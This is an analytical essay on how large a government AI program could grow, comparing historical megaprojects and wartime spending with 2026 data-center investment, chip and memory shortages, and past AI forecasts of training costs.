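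A war may not raise military spending as a share of GDP. The 1991 Gulf War cost $61 billion, but foreign governments contributed $48 billion, and the American share kept falling after the Cold War. The Gulf War was the only military operation in the Congressional Research Service survey that required no increase in the share.

Britain in the 1930s is the most serious case of a threat that did not quickly lead to a surge in spending. Germany sharply increased military spending from 1934, but Britain's share grew slowly until 1937. Marzian and Trebesch blame the Treasury, which insisted on a balanced budget and repeatedly vetoed requests from defense experts. They were writing to persuade Germany to borrow for defense, and they give less weight to the Treasury's reasons for caution, which included public debt above 150% of GDP. But by Harrison's figures, the military share of Britain's national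 income almost tripled between 1939 and 1940, so Britain could almost certainly have spent more in 1936.

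## Why appropriated money runs ahead of real resources

The lag between budget authority and outlays depends on what the government is buying. A large new buyer also pushes up prices, so the money it spends may buy less than planners expected.

### How fast an appropriation turns into payments

The Department of Defense publishes the spend-out rates it expects for each of its accounts. These are percentages of an appropriation, leaving out pay and fuel:

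| Account | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing, defense-wide | 38.9 | 36.7 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Procurement, defense-wide | 17.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Air Force aircraft | 10.0 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Navy ships | 3.5 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Army construction | 2.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 |

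Research money is spent quickly because much of it pays people who already work in laboratories. Construction money is spent slowly because builders need a site, a design and permits before they incur large costs.

Suppose Congress votes $100 billion for government AI data centers, with $50 billion for equipment, $30 billion for construction and $20 billion for research. At the defense-wide rates for equipment and research and the Army's rate for construction, the payments would look like this, in billions of dollars:

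| Year | Equipment | Construction | Research | Total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 31.7 | 48.6 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 23.9 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 89.9 |

After two years the government would have paid out less than half of the $100 billion. The appropriation is about 0.3% of American GDP, but annual outlays would peak at about 0.09%. If Congress appropriated $100 billion every year, each year's outlays would equal the running total from a single appropriation: $17 billion in the first year, $49 billion in the second and $90 billion in the fifth.

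These rates describe ordinary budgets, and money may be spent more slowly in a surge. At the defense-wide rate, the procurement money that Congress voted in fiscal 1951 and 1952 would have led to outlays of about $17 billion by June 1952. The Pentagon paid out $15.1 billion, some of it for older orders. Part of the difference may come from the large share of aircraft in the Korean War orders.

A government buying AI chips from companies that already make them could probably pay faster than this. If suppliers asked for money up front, it could pay before delivery, and outlays would then overstate what the program had received.

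### When extra money raises prices

Economists describe how readily producers respond to higher prices with the elasticity of supply:

elasticity of supply = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in price brings forth 5% more of the product. For large changes it is easier to work with multiples. Spending is price times quantity, so when the elasticity is constant:

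quantity multiple = (spending multiple)^(elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity))

This is what happens when spending doubles:

| Elasticity of supply | Increase in quantity | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on 2.5 million AI chips at $40,000 each, and a government then enters the market with another $100 billion. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, producers make 3.15 million chips and the price rises to about $63,500. The government gets half of the chips, roughly 1.6 million. The original buyers, still spending $100 billion, get the other half, which is 37% fewer than before. The program's accounts would show $100 billion of chips, but the country would have only 650,000 more chips than without the program.

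The elasticity depends on how long producers have to respond. Within a few months they can add shifts and run machines harder. Over several years they can build new plants, so the same extra spending buys much more. A slower ramp can therefore be cheaper, an argument that helped justify the stretch-out of 1951.

### What federal research money did to scientists' pay

People can be as hard to supply as equipment. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists responds little to pay, so much of a budget increase might go to higher pay for people already doing the work. Using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defense-related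 fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, did not get the same raises. This makes the result more convincing, because a general boom in engineering pay would probably have raised their pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. A program that appeared to buy the work of 150 extra scientists might have bought the work of only 100 to 115. He also argued that federal money crowds out private research because it raises scientists' salaries, which companies with no government contracts then have to match.

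Other studies find that public research encourages private research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors more federal research funding, cites several in *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021). One study found that each dollar added to the stock of government research led companies to invest another 27 cents. This does not directly contradict Goolsbee, because the 27 cents measures spending. If companies have to pay their scientists more, their research budgets can rise without any more research taking place.

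The number of scientists can also grow over time. *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes a July 2026 working paper from the Congressional Budget Office that estimates the value of federal research partly from how it expands the number and education of researchers. Because a doctorate takes years, Goolsbee's result is probably the better guide to the start of a surge, and the Congressional Budget Office paper to the following decade.

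Most AI spending goes to machines, so a companion study is more relevant. *Investment Subsidies and Wages in Capital Goods Industries* (Goolsbee, 1998) finds that when the government subsidizes investment, much of the benefit goes to equipment makers and their workers. The AI boom has a similar pattern. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that most of the extra money has gone to six companies that make chips, memory and related equipment: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

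### Spending and computing power in late 2026

In October 2026 the market research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for capital expenditure by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies. It now expects $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. It gave three main reasons: complete servers would cost more, shortages were raising the price of parts, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. The first two are price increases and the third moves spending to an earlier year, so none of them adds computing power.

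In the same forecast, the value of AI servers rises by more than 90% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, while shipments rise by about 36%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026), which covers servers of every kind, shows a similar gap for 2026, with revenue up 54% and shipments up about 12%.

These gaps overstate the inflation, because newer servers do more computing than the ones they replace. IDC attributes the revenue growth to both richer configurations and component costs. Computing power is almost certainly growing faster than shipments, and may still be getting cheaper per operation. The forecast revision is clearer evidence that spending and computing power have diverged, because the nine companies' budgets rose for reasons unrelated to what the servers can do.

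Orders are also far ahead of deliveries. In the quarter ending July 31, Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers and took $60.9 billion of new orders, EconoTimes reported. Its backlog reached $95 billion, almost six quarters of sales at that pace. Dell's AI server revenue had doubled in a year, mainly because it sold more units rather than because prices rose. This suggests that supply can still grow quickly, though Dell's growth may have come partly at its rivals' expense.

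In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing computing capacity (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). One supplier, IREN, pushed a revenue target back into 2027 (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*, 2026). Satellite images pointed to construction delays at the suppliers' sites (ServerNews, *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*, 2026). Microsoft had the money and wanted the capacity, so the cut is a sign of scarce supply rather than weaker demand.

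Some changes in Microsoft's budget have causes other than supply. In May the company planned to spend $190 billion, about $25 billion of which TrendForce (2026) attributed to more expensive components. The cut to $175 billion in July reflected an accounting change, also described by Directions on Microsoft (2026), in which Microsoft was moving more of its future data center leases into a category it does not count as capital expenditure. Estimates of computing power based on company budgets need to exclude such changes.

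### What is scarce, and for how long

Memory prices have risen most sharply. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), contract prices for DRAM, a server's working memory, rose 64% in the second half of 2025. TrendForce expected them to rise about another 270% in 2026, to roughly six times their mid-2025 level. It expected the supply of memory for servers and AI chips to grow only 27% in 2027. Comparing that growth with the previous year's price rise gives a supply elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the formula. Even this may be too high, since some of the growth would have happened without the price rise.

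TrendForce also estimated that memory would take 68% of the nine cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027. This looks much too high, because it would come to more than $900 billion, not far below TrendForce's own October forecast for worldwide server sales that year.

Memory makers are building new plants, but Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* does not expect the new supply until 2029 or 2030. TrendForce expects some new plants to increase production earlier, in the second half of 2027. Those plants were probably under way before the worst of the shortage, while a company that reacted to 2026 prices would have to wait until the end of the decade for new supply.

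Other inputs have long lead times too. Except for memory, the figures below are rough lead times typical of the mid-2020s, and some may be longer now.

| Input | Time to add supply | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 3–4 years | Building a plant and installing its specialized machines |
| Memory | 1–4 years | Completing plants under way, then building new ones |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 years | Adding production lines |
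| Transformers and gas turbines | 2–5 years | Working through full order books |
| Grid connections | 2–7 years | Studies, permits and new power lines |
| Skilled builders | 4–5 years | Training an electrician through an apprenticeship |

Advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of fast memory in a single unit, so a packaging shortage can delay the use of finished processors. Builders are easier to find than the table suggests, because a data center can hire electricians away from other construction projects. That raises pay and slows the other projects, much as federal money did in Goolsbee's study.

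Data centers can also take years to build. Meta, for example, will not begin leasing two large sites in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

### Is power or chip supply the tighter limit?

Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), researchers at IDC, write that power, cooling and the readiness of facilities increasingly limit new AI deployments, in addition to chips and memory. Microsoft's late deliveries support this, since the trouble was at construction sites. So does a filing, quoted by Klein, in which Anthropic says it has made arrangements involving dedicated power generation. Having chips without the electricity to run them would resemble the problem American planners worried about in 1942, when they feared ending up with aircraft without wings.

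The case for chips as the main limit rests largely on prices. When several inputs are necessary, the scarcest one usually becomes the most expensive, and by this test memory and chips were scarcer than power in 2026. Buyers can also use gas turbines on site instead of a grid connection, but they have no substitute for an advanced chip. They can afford to pay heavily for fast power because it is a smaller part of the bill than computing equipment. Google put about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter into servers and networking, and 35% into data centers. With that split, doubling the cost of the buildings and their power supply would raise the total by about 35%.

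The world's data center power capacity was also on course to rise about 29% in 2026, to 155 gigawatts, according to a TrendForce release carried by ohsem.me (2026). The increase of about 35 gigawatts is almost five times what Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would need. However, other customers have already claimed most of the new capacity, so a government could get it quickly only by displacing them.

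On this evidence, chips and memory are the tighter limit on total computing power through 2027, while electricity and construction often determine which sites open on time. Electricity and construction could quickly become the tighter limit. If new plants doubled the supply of chips in 2029, the grid connections to run them would have to be well under way by then.

### What loosens the limit

The fastest way to get more computing power for one purpose is to take it from another. A government could take over servers that are already running, possibly within weeks or months, without building a new factory. It could also use priority orders, as the United States did for vaccine suppliers in 2020, to move its purchases ahead of everyone else's. Both methods only reallocate supply, so, like the Manhattan Project's priority ratings, they suit a small program better than a large one.

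Diverting factories from civilian products can add some supply within a year, because DRAM plants can switch part of their output from phones and personal computers to servers. But high prices have already led them to switch much of it. TrendForce estimates that servers and AI chips will use 51% of DRAM output in 2026. Even if a government banned all other uses, as the War Production Board banned civilian cars, the supply for servers and AI chips would grow to slightly less than double. After that, only new plants could increase it.

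Advance purchase commitments encourage companies to build those plants. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. These commitments cover energy and inventory as well as chips. A company can sign such a contract in months, but for the first few years the contract mainly secures a place in the queue. It increases total supply only when the new capacity opens, two to four years later for chips and memory.

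A state can also pay for plants itself, as the Defense Plant Corporation did during the Second World War. This removes the company's financial risk but saves little construction time, as the Army found with its shell plant at Mesquite, which is far simpler than a chip plant.

A crash AI program would therefore compete during its first year or two for a supply it could hardly enlarge. It could avoid some waste by placing long-term orders immediately and timing its larger purchases for when new plants open, much as Kuznets wanted to reschedule munitions production in 1942.

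## How AI forecasters have used the benchmarks

AI forecasters have used the Manhattan Project and Apollo as spending benchmarks since at least 2018. Some treated the programs' peak of 0.4% of GDP as a likely budget for a government AI project. Others treated it, or a figure near it, as the most anyone could spend on training a single model.

### When more money would help

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when a government could greatly speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain. They thought a government that saw AGI as strategically vital might spend 0.4% of GDP on it, or about $80 billion a year at the time. Scientific projects with lower stakes had cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build.

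Money on this scale would help only if researchers already knew what to spend it on. Levin and Maas use "runway" for the stage when scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and the remaining questions are clear enough for a massively funded engineering project to answer. A crash program could then do more than a decade's work in three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, or in eight at most, like Apollo.

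A field reaches the runway when its problem has enough "surface area", meaning that many people can work on separate parts of it at once. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. Before then, nobody could have listed tasks for extra engineers, such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosives around a bomb's core. By 1942, separate teams could work on these tasks at the same time. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material, which suggests that a field can be on the runway before researchers have settled every question.

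Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely still approaching the runway. They also considered that it might already be there, if making existing systems much larger was enough to reach AGI, or that there might never be a runway, because one cheap and sudden breakthrough would complete the work. They took companies' behavior as evidence that the field had not reached the runway. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion a year, yet no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year.

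The same test gives a very different result in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on AI forecasts, finds that improvement since 2020 has come from giant data centers, which fits the second possibility best. Investors now clearly believe that money buys progress. But much of their spending pays for serving today's customers, so it is weaker evidence about AGI than the test assumes. Investors and governments can also be wrong. Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American military spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in a premature attempt at something like AGI.

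Levin and Maas underestimated what the private sector could afford. They described a Manhattan-scale effort as 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects and "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Six years later, American investment in data centers was running at about ten times their $80 billion figure for such an effort.

### The cost of a single training run

In 2018 the computing power used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every three and a half months. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when cost would end this trend. Carey assumed that the American government would spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. The largest to date, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million, so spending could grow 20,000-fold. Even as chips got cheaper, the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold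 every 1.1 to 1.4 years and would reach the limit in five to six years. Private companies would reach their limit sooner, because Carey set it at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google.

The 1% figure overstated the Manhattan Project's share of GDP because, like Tunguz's 0.9%, it came from dividing several years of spending by GDP in 1945 alone. The mistake turned out not to matter, because growth slowed long before any experiment cost $200 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022, whereas Carey's trend implied five- to eightfold.

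Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy used a similar limit. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hadshar quotes her reasoning for the spending figures in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. For 2040, she looked at what a large technology company could raise. The biggest had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, so one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a single project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of that, leaving about $100 billion for the final run.

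Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years means doubling about every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in her text and used 2.5 in her model. She also capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once spending reached that cap, it would grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

Cotra used the megaprojects to set her cap on training-run spending. She put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of one year's GDP and that of Apollo's four peak years at 3.6%. Both figures look too high. The Manhattan Project's yearly shares of GDP add up to about 1.0%, and even NASA's whole budget, which peaked at 0.76% of GDP, cannot have totalled much more than 3% over four years. A lower cap would have changed little in the near term, because with costs doubling every 2.5 years, a training run would not have reached 1% of GDP until about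 2047.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI and other possible catastrophes. They included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 30 of these answered the question on training costs. Their median answers imply much slower growth than Cotra expected:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
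|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time after that | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Implied cost in 2050 | About $500 billion (at the cap) | About $300 million |

Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, or that developers would run short of text to train on. Using the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms in Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending is the largest single reason.

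Training costs passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure by 2023, according to Hadshar. Cotra had become less confident in a $1 billion run by 2025 after technology shares fell in 2022, but Astral Codex Ten judges that she was close on willingness to spend. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective computing power grew more than tenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Her forecast was therefore too slow for reasons that had little to do with megaprojects.

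Her 1% cap remains untested. It applies to the cost of a single training run, so the 2.5% of GDP that the United States now invests in data centers does not exceed it. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates that training today's frontier models takes around 10^26 operations. At 2025 prices, a run of that size would need about $660 million of chips running for 100 days, and the chips would have most of their useful life left. A run fifty times larger would cost far less than the cap, which is now roughly $340 billion.

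### A trillion dollars a year

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of American GDP (Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*). He expected worldwide investment to roughly double every year, from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028. He thought the largest training cluster would grow faster, with its computing power roughly tripling each year, and would cost more than $1 trillion by 2030.

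Aschenbrenner priced clusters by what they cost to build, and put the one behind GPT-4 at about $500 million. People often quoted $100 million for training the model, which is closer to the price of renting the chips for a few months. Cotra's $1 billion was for the computing used in one run, so comparing the two forecasts without adjusting them could lead to an error of a factor of five.

Aschenbrenner listed several precedents to show that $1 trillion a year was plausible. He noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which he called surprisingly small. British railway companies invested about 40% of one year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, and American telecommunications companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's prices between 1996 and 2001. During the Second World War, Britain and Japan each borrowed over 100% of GDP, and the United States borrowed over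 60%.

The railways are the best match. Their 40% averages about 4% a year, slightly more than the 3% he expected for AI, and private investors paid for them in the hope of a profit. The wartime loans show how much a state can raise when its survival is at stake, but they are poor evidence of what shareholders will fund. He also cited China, which has put more than 40% of its GDP into investment for two decades, but that figure includes every road, factory and apartment block. A smaller flaw is that his 3% divides worldwide investment by US GDP alone.

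Aschenbrenner's forecast has proved too low so far. The nine cloud companies in TrendForce's October forecast are on course to spend $957 billion in 2026, which EconoTimes reports is 106% more than in 2025. That is nearly twice his estimate for the year, although the total includes some spending unrelated to AI and reflects the jump in memory prices. S&P Global Ratings expects investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*).

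Other parts of Aschenbrenner's argument have done less well. *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026), a review that Anthropic's Claude researched and largely wrote, found infrastructure ahead of his forecast but revenue behind it. He had expected a large technology company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and the best figure the review found was $60 billion. The review also found that the government had responded more slowly than he predicted. The United States has approached his investment figures without the state project he thought national security might require.

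### From $244 billion a year to one training run

Berg and Ho used the benchmark to estimate computing power. They assumed that an American project would receive 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion, in each of three years and then use all its chips for a single run. Their calculation goes like this:

| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
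| Spending on hardware | 80% of the total | $586 billion |
| Improvement in chips | 30% more computing per dollar each year | Equal to $779 billion at 2025 prices |
| Speed of the chips | 22 billion operations per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10^29 operations |
| Share of capacity that does useful work | 40% | 5.9 × 10^28 operations |
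| Simpler arithmetic | Twice the speed, using less precise numbers | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

They also made an estimate from Nvidia's sales instead of a budget. Extending the trend in sales to American customers gave computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. They estimated that running these for 100 days would yield about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between this result and the budget-based one. It is also close to the roughly 1.9 × 10^29 operations that 27 million H100s would produce under the assumptions in the table.

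A run of that size would be about 500 times larger than the one that trained Grok 3, the largest known model when they wrote. To reach it by the end of 2027, the largest run would have to grow about twelvefold a year, three times the usual rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The project could outpace that growth only by devoting a much larger share of the existing chips to one run.

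Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. An H100 and its share of a server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, and Berg and Ho add 10% for cooling and other overhead, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but at the 40% a year that Berg and Ho assume, getting down to 7.4 gigawatts would take almost five years of progress. It seems likelier that they multiplied the power by their assumed 40% utilization, since two years of progress would then be enough. That step would understate the power, because a chip draws most of its full power even when it completes only 40% of the operations it theoretically could. Without it, the estimate would be about 18.5 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb, one kilowatt for each H100 equivalent, gives 27 gigawatts.

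This weakens Berg and Ho's case that power would be easy to find. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027, which the government could direct to the project under the Defense Production Act at a cost of about $8 billion. They also suggested expanding sites already under development in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity from nearby plants. Either plan could supply 7.4 gigawatts, but supplying 18.5 gigawatts would probably require spreading the run across several sites. They considered a single site because it was the hardest case for the grid.

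Berg and Ho said they were neither predicting nor recommending such a project. They warned that a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might both prompt the government to act and cut off the chip supply. They also did not account for how the project's own purchases would affect chip prices. With supply as tight as it was in 2026, higher prices could easily leave the project with much less computing power than they estimated. Their deadline is still a year away, but no government has started such a project.

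### Why 0.4% looked like an upper limit

Levin and Maas's figure of $80 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, seemed enormous for AI in 2020. They cited an estimate that training GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had used $12 million of computing. Their annual figure was more than 6,000 times as much. Neither the atomic bomb program nor the Moon landing had reached the limit of what American industry could supply, but they were the most famous examples of a government paying whatever a technical goal required, so it was natural to assume that AI would not cost more.

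Forecasters also misjudged companies by looking at their research budgets, which are a poor guide to what a company will spend on assets it expects to earn money. Carey's $20 billion limit and Levin and Maas's view that only a state could pay both relied on these budgets. The bomb and the Moon landing brought in no revenue, so their funding depended entirely on political support. But a data center can attract customers, and the prospect of more customers helps its owner borrow for the next one. Cotra and Aschenbrenner came closer because they considered how much companies could borrow and what earlier investors had put into railways.

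The 0.4% figure also covers only one program with one goal. Total AI investment covers many competing developers, each with its own data centers, and much of their equipment runs finished models for customers instead of training new ones. The benchmark may still be a reasonable guess at the budget of a single government AI project, but it is not a sound limit on investment by the whole industry.

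## What the historical shares would mean for AI budgets now

American businesses now invest about six times as large a share of GDP in data centers and their equipment as the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Another surge would add to this investment, so its effect depends on the current level, and published measures of that level differ.

Klein gives a national figure and a total for six companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Fitzgerald adds up the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The highest figure is the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh's projection to 2032 in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). All the other shares use GDP of $33.6 trillion, the level Furman's figures imply.

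| Measure | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, telecom equipment and data center buildings in the US, third quarter of 2026 | $840 billion a year | 2.5% |
| Four companies' planned capital expenditure, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.1–2.2% |
| Six companies' capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | $1 trillion a year | 3.0% |
| AI data centers and their power supply, average for 2025–2032 | $1.3 trillion a year | 3.63% |

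The 2.5% covers investment by all businesses in the United States, so it includes office laptops and phone networks that have little to do with AI. Between 2009 and 2024, before the boom, the same categories averaged 1.3% of GDP. Subtracting that average leaves 1.2% of GDP as a rough measure of the investment AI has added. Companies import much of the equipment, so AI investment adds less to GDP than companies spend, as James Hamilton points out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

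Company spending plans cover everything the companies build, anywhere in the world. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of its $79 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter, and much of the rest goes to warehouses and delivery. But a total for four companies leaves out their smaller competitors, as well as AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are starting to build for themselves.

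Van Nieuwerburgh counts only AI data centers but includes their power infrastructure. He estimates that each gigawatt of capacity costs $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at that price. The rest of his $10.3 trillion total would go to projects that open later. His average is above today's level mainly because he expects investment to keep growing. If investment was no more than 2.5% of GDP in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average at least 4% for the following six years to reach his average.

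The 2.5% is the best starting point for an American surge because it measures investment that has already happened inside the United States.

### What governments spend

The American government spends very little on AI by comparison. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for descriptions that mention AI. They found $7.2 billion of obligations in new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, or about $2.9 billion a year, which is less than 0.01% of GDP.

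The same contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion if agencies placed every order the contracts allow, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that. Much of this value is in contracts that set a price separately for each order, so it is closer to a ceiling than a budget. Denford and colleagues report that obligations grew by 966% from their previous survey, but that survey covered about 20 months and the new one about 30, so obligations per month grew roughly sevenfold.

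Larger sums may follow. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, a program with no funding in earlier years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. All of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists much smaller civilian requests, which total about $430 million. The largest are $202 million for the Environmental Protection Agency and $166 million for the FBI.

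Together these sums come to about $7.5 billion a year, or 0.02% of GDP. A search of contract descriptions misses classified programs, researchers' salaries and AI bought as part of something else, but even three times this total would be less than 0.1% of GDP. Private investment is more than a hundred times the $7.5 billion.

The government could find more money if it wanted to. The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, $445 billion more than the year before, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. That increase is about 1.3% of GDP, three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Spending it on AI would be harder. Officials at four agencies told GAO that they lacked the specialists to judge AI bids and that normal purchasing was too slow for the technology, according to GovWin IQ.

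China's government publishes no comparable total. It funds AI through ministries, local governments, state investment funds, state banks and state-owned telecom companies, so outsiders can only guess roughly at the sum. Company spending is easier to see. TrendForce expects capital expenditure by ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to grow by more than 80% in 2026. Its August forecast, reported in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), implies that the four will spend roughly $90 billion to $100 billion, or about 0.5% of Chinese GDP.

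### The precedents in current dollars

The dollar amounts below are based on the rise in GDP share, which leaves out the forces a country already had.

| Precedent | Peak share of GDP | Rise in share (percentage points) | The same rise today, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.42% | 0.42 | $140 billion |
| NASA during Apollo | 0.76% | 0.62 | $210 billion |
| Korean War rearmament, without the war itself | – | 4–5 | $1.3–1.7 trillion |
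| Korean War rearmament, total | 13.8% | 8.9 | $3.0 trillion |
| Second World War, from 1940 | 43.3% | 40.6 | $13.6 trillion |

The Soviet Union spent 1.5% to 3% of its output on military research. The same share of U.S. GDP now would be $500 billion to $1 trillion a year. All these amounts grow with the economy. U.S. GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

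The wartime sums are large even compared with the whole federal budget. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projected federal outlays of $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, or 23.3% of GDP, and revenues of 17.5% of GDP. An AI program on the scale of the Korean War would increase outlays by 40%, and one on the scale of the Second World War would nearly triple them.

The government also has a larger deficit now than it did under Truman, at 5.8% of GDP compared with 1.1% in fiscal 1950. Raising taxes by 4.6% of GDP, as Congress did between fiscal 1950 and 1952, would not close the existing deficit, so the government would have to borrow for a Korea-sized AI program or cut other spending heavily.

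### Adding a surge to today's investment

If government money came on top of private investment, total spending would grow by this multiple:

multiple = (current share + added share) ÷ current share

Adding 8.9 points to a share of 2.5% of GDP gives 11.4%, about 4.6 times the starting share. An annual growth factor of 1.7 means the share grows by 70% a year. The row for Korean rearmament without the war uses 4.5 points, the middle of its range.

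| Size of the addition | Ramp time (years) | Multiple from 2.5% | Annual growth factor | Multiple from 1.2% | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| NASA during Apollo | 5 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| Korean rearmament without the war | 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Korean rearmament, total | 3 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Second World War | 4 | 17 | 2.0 | 35 | 2.4 |

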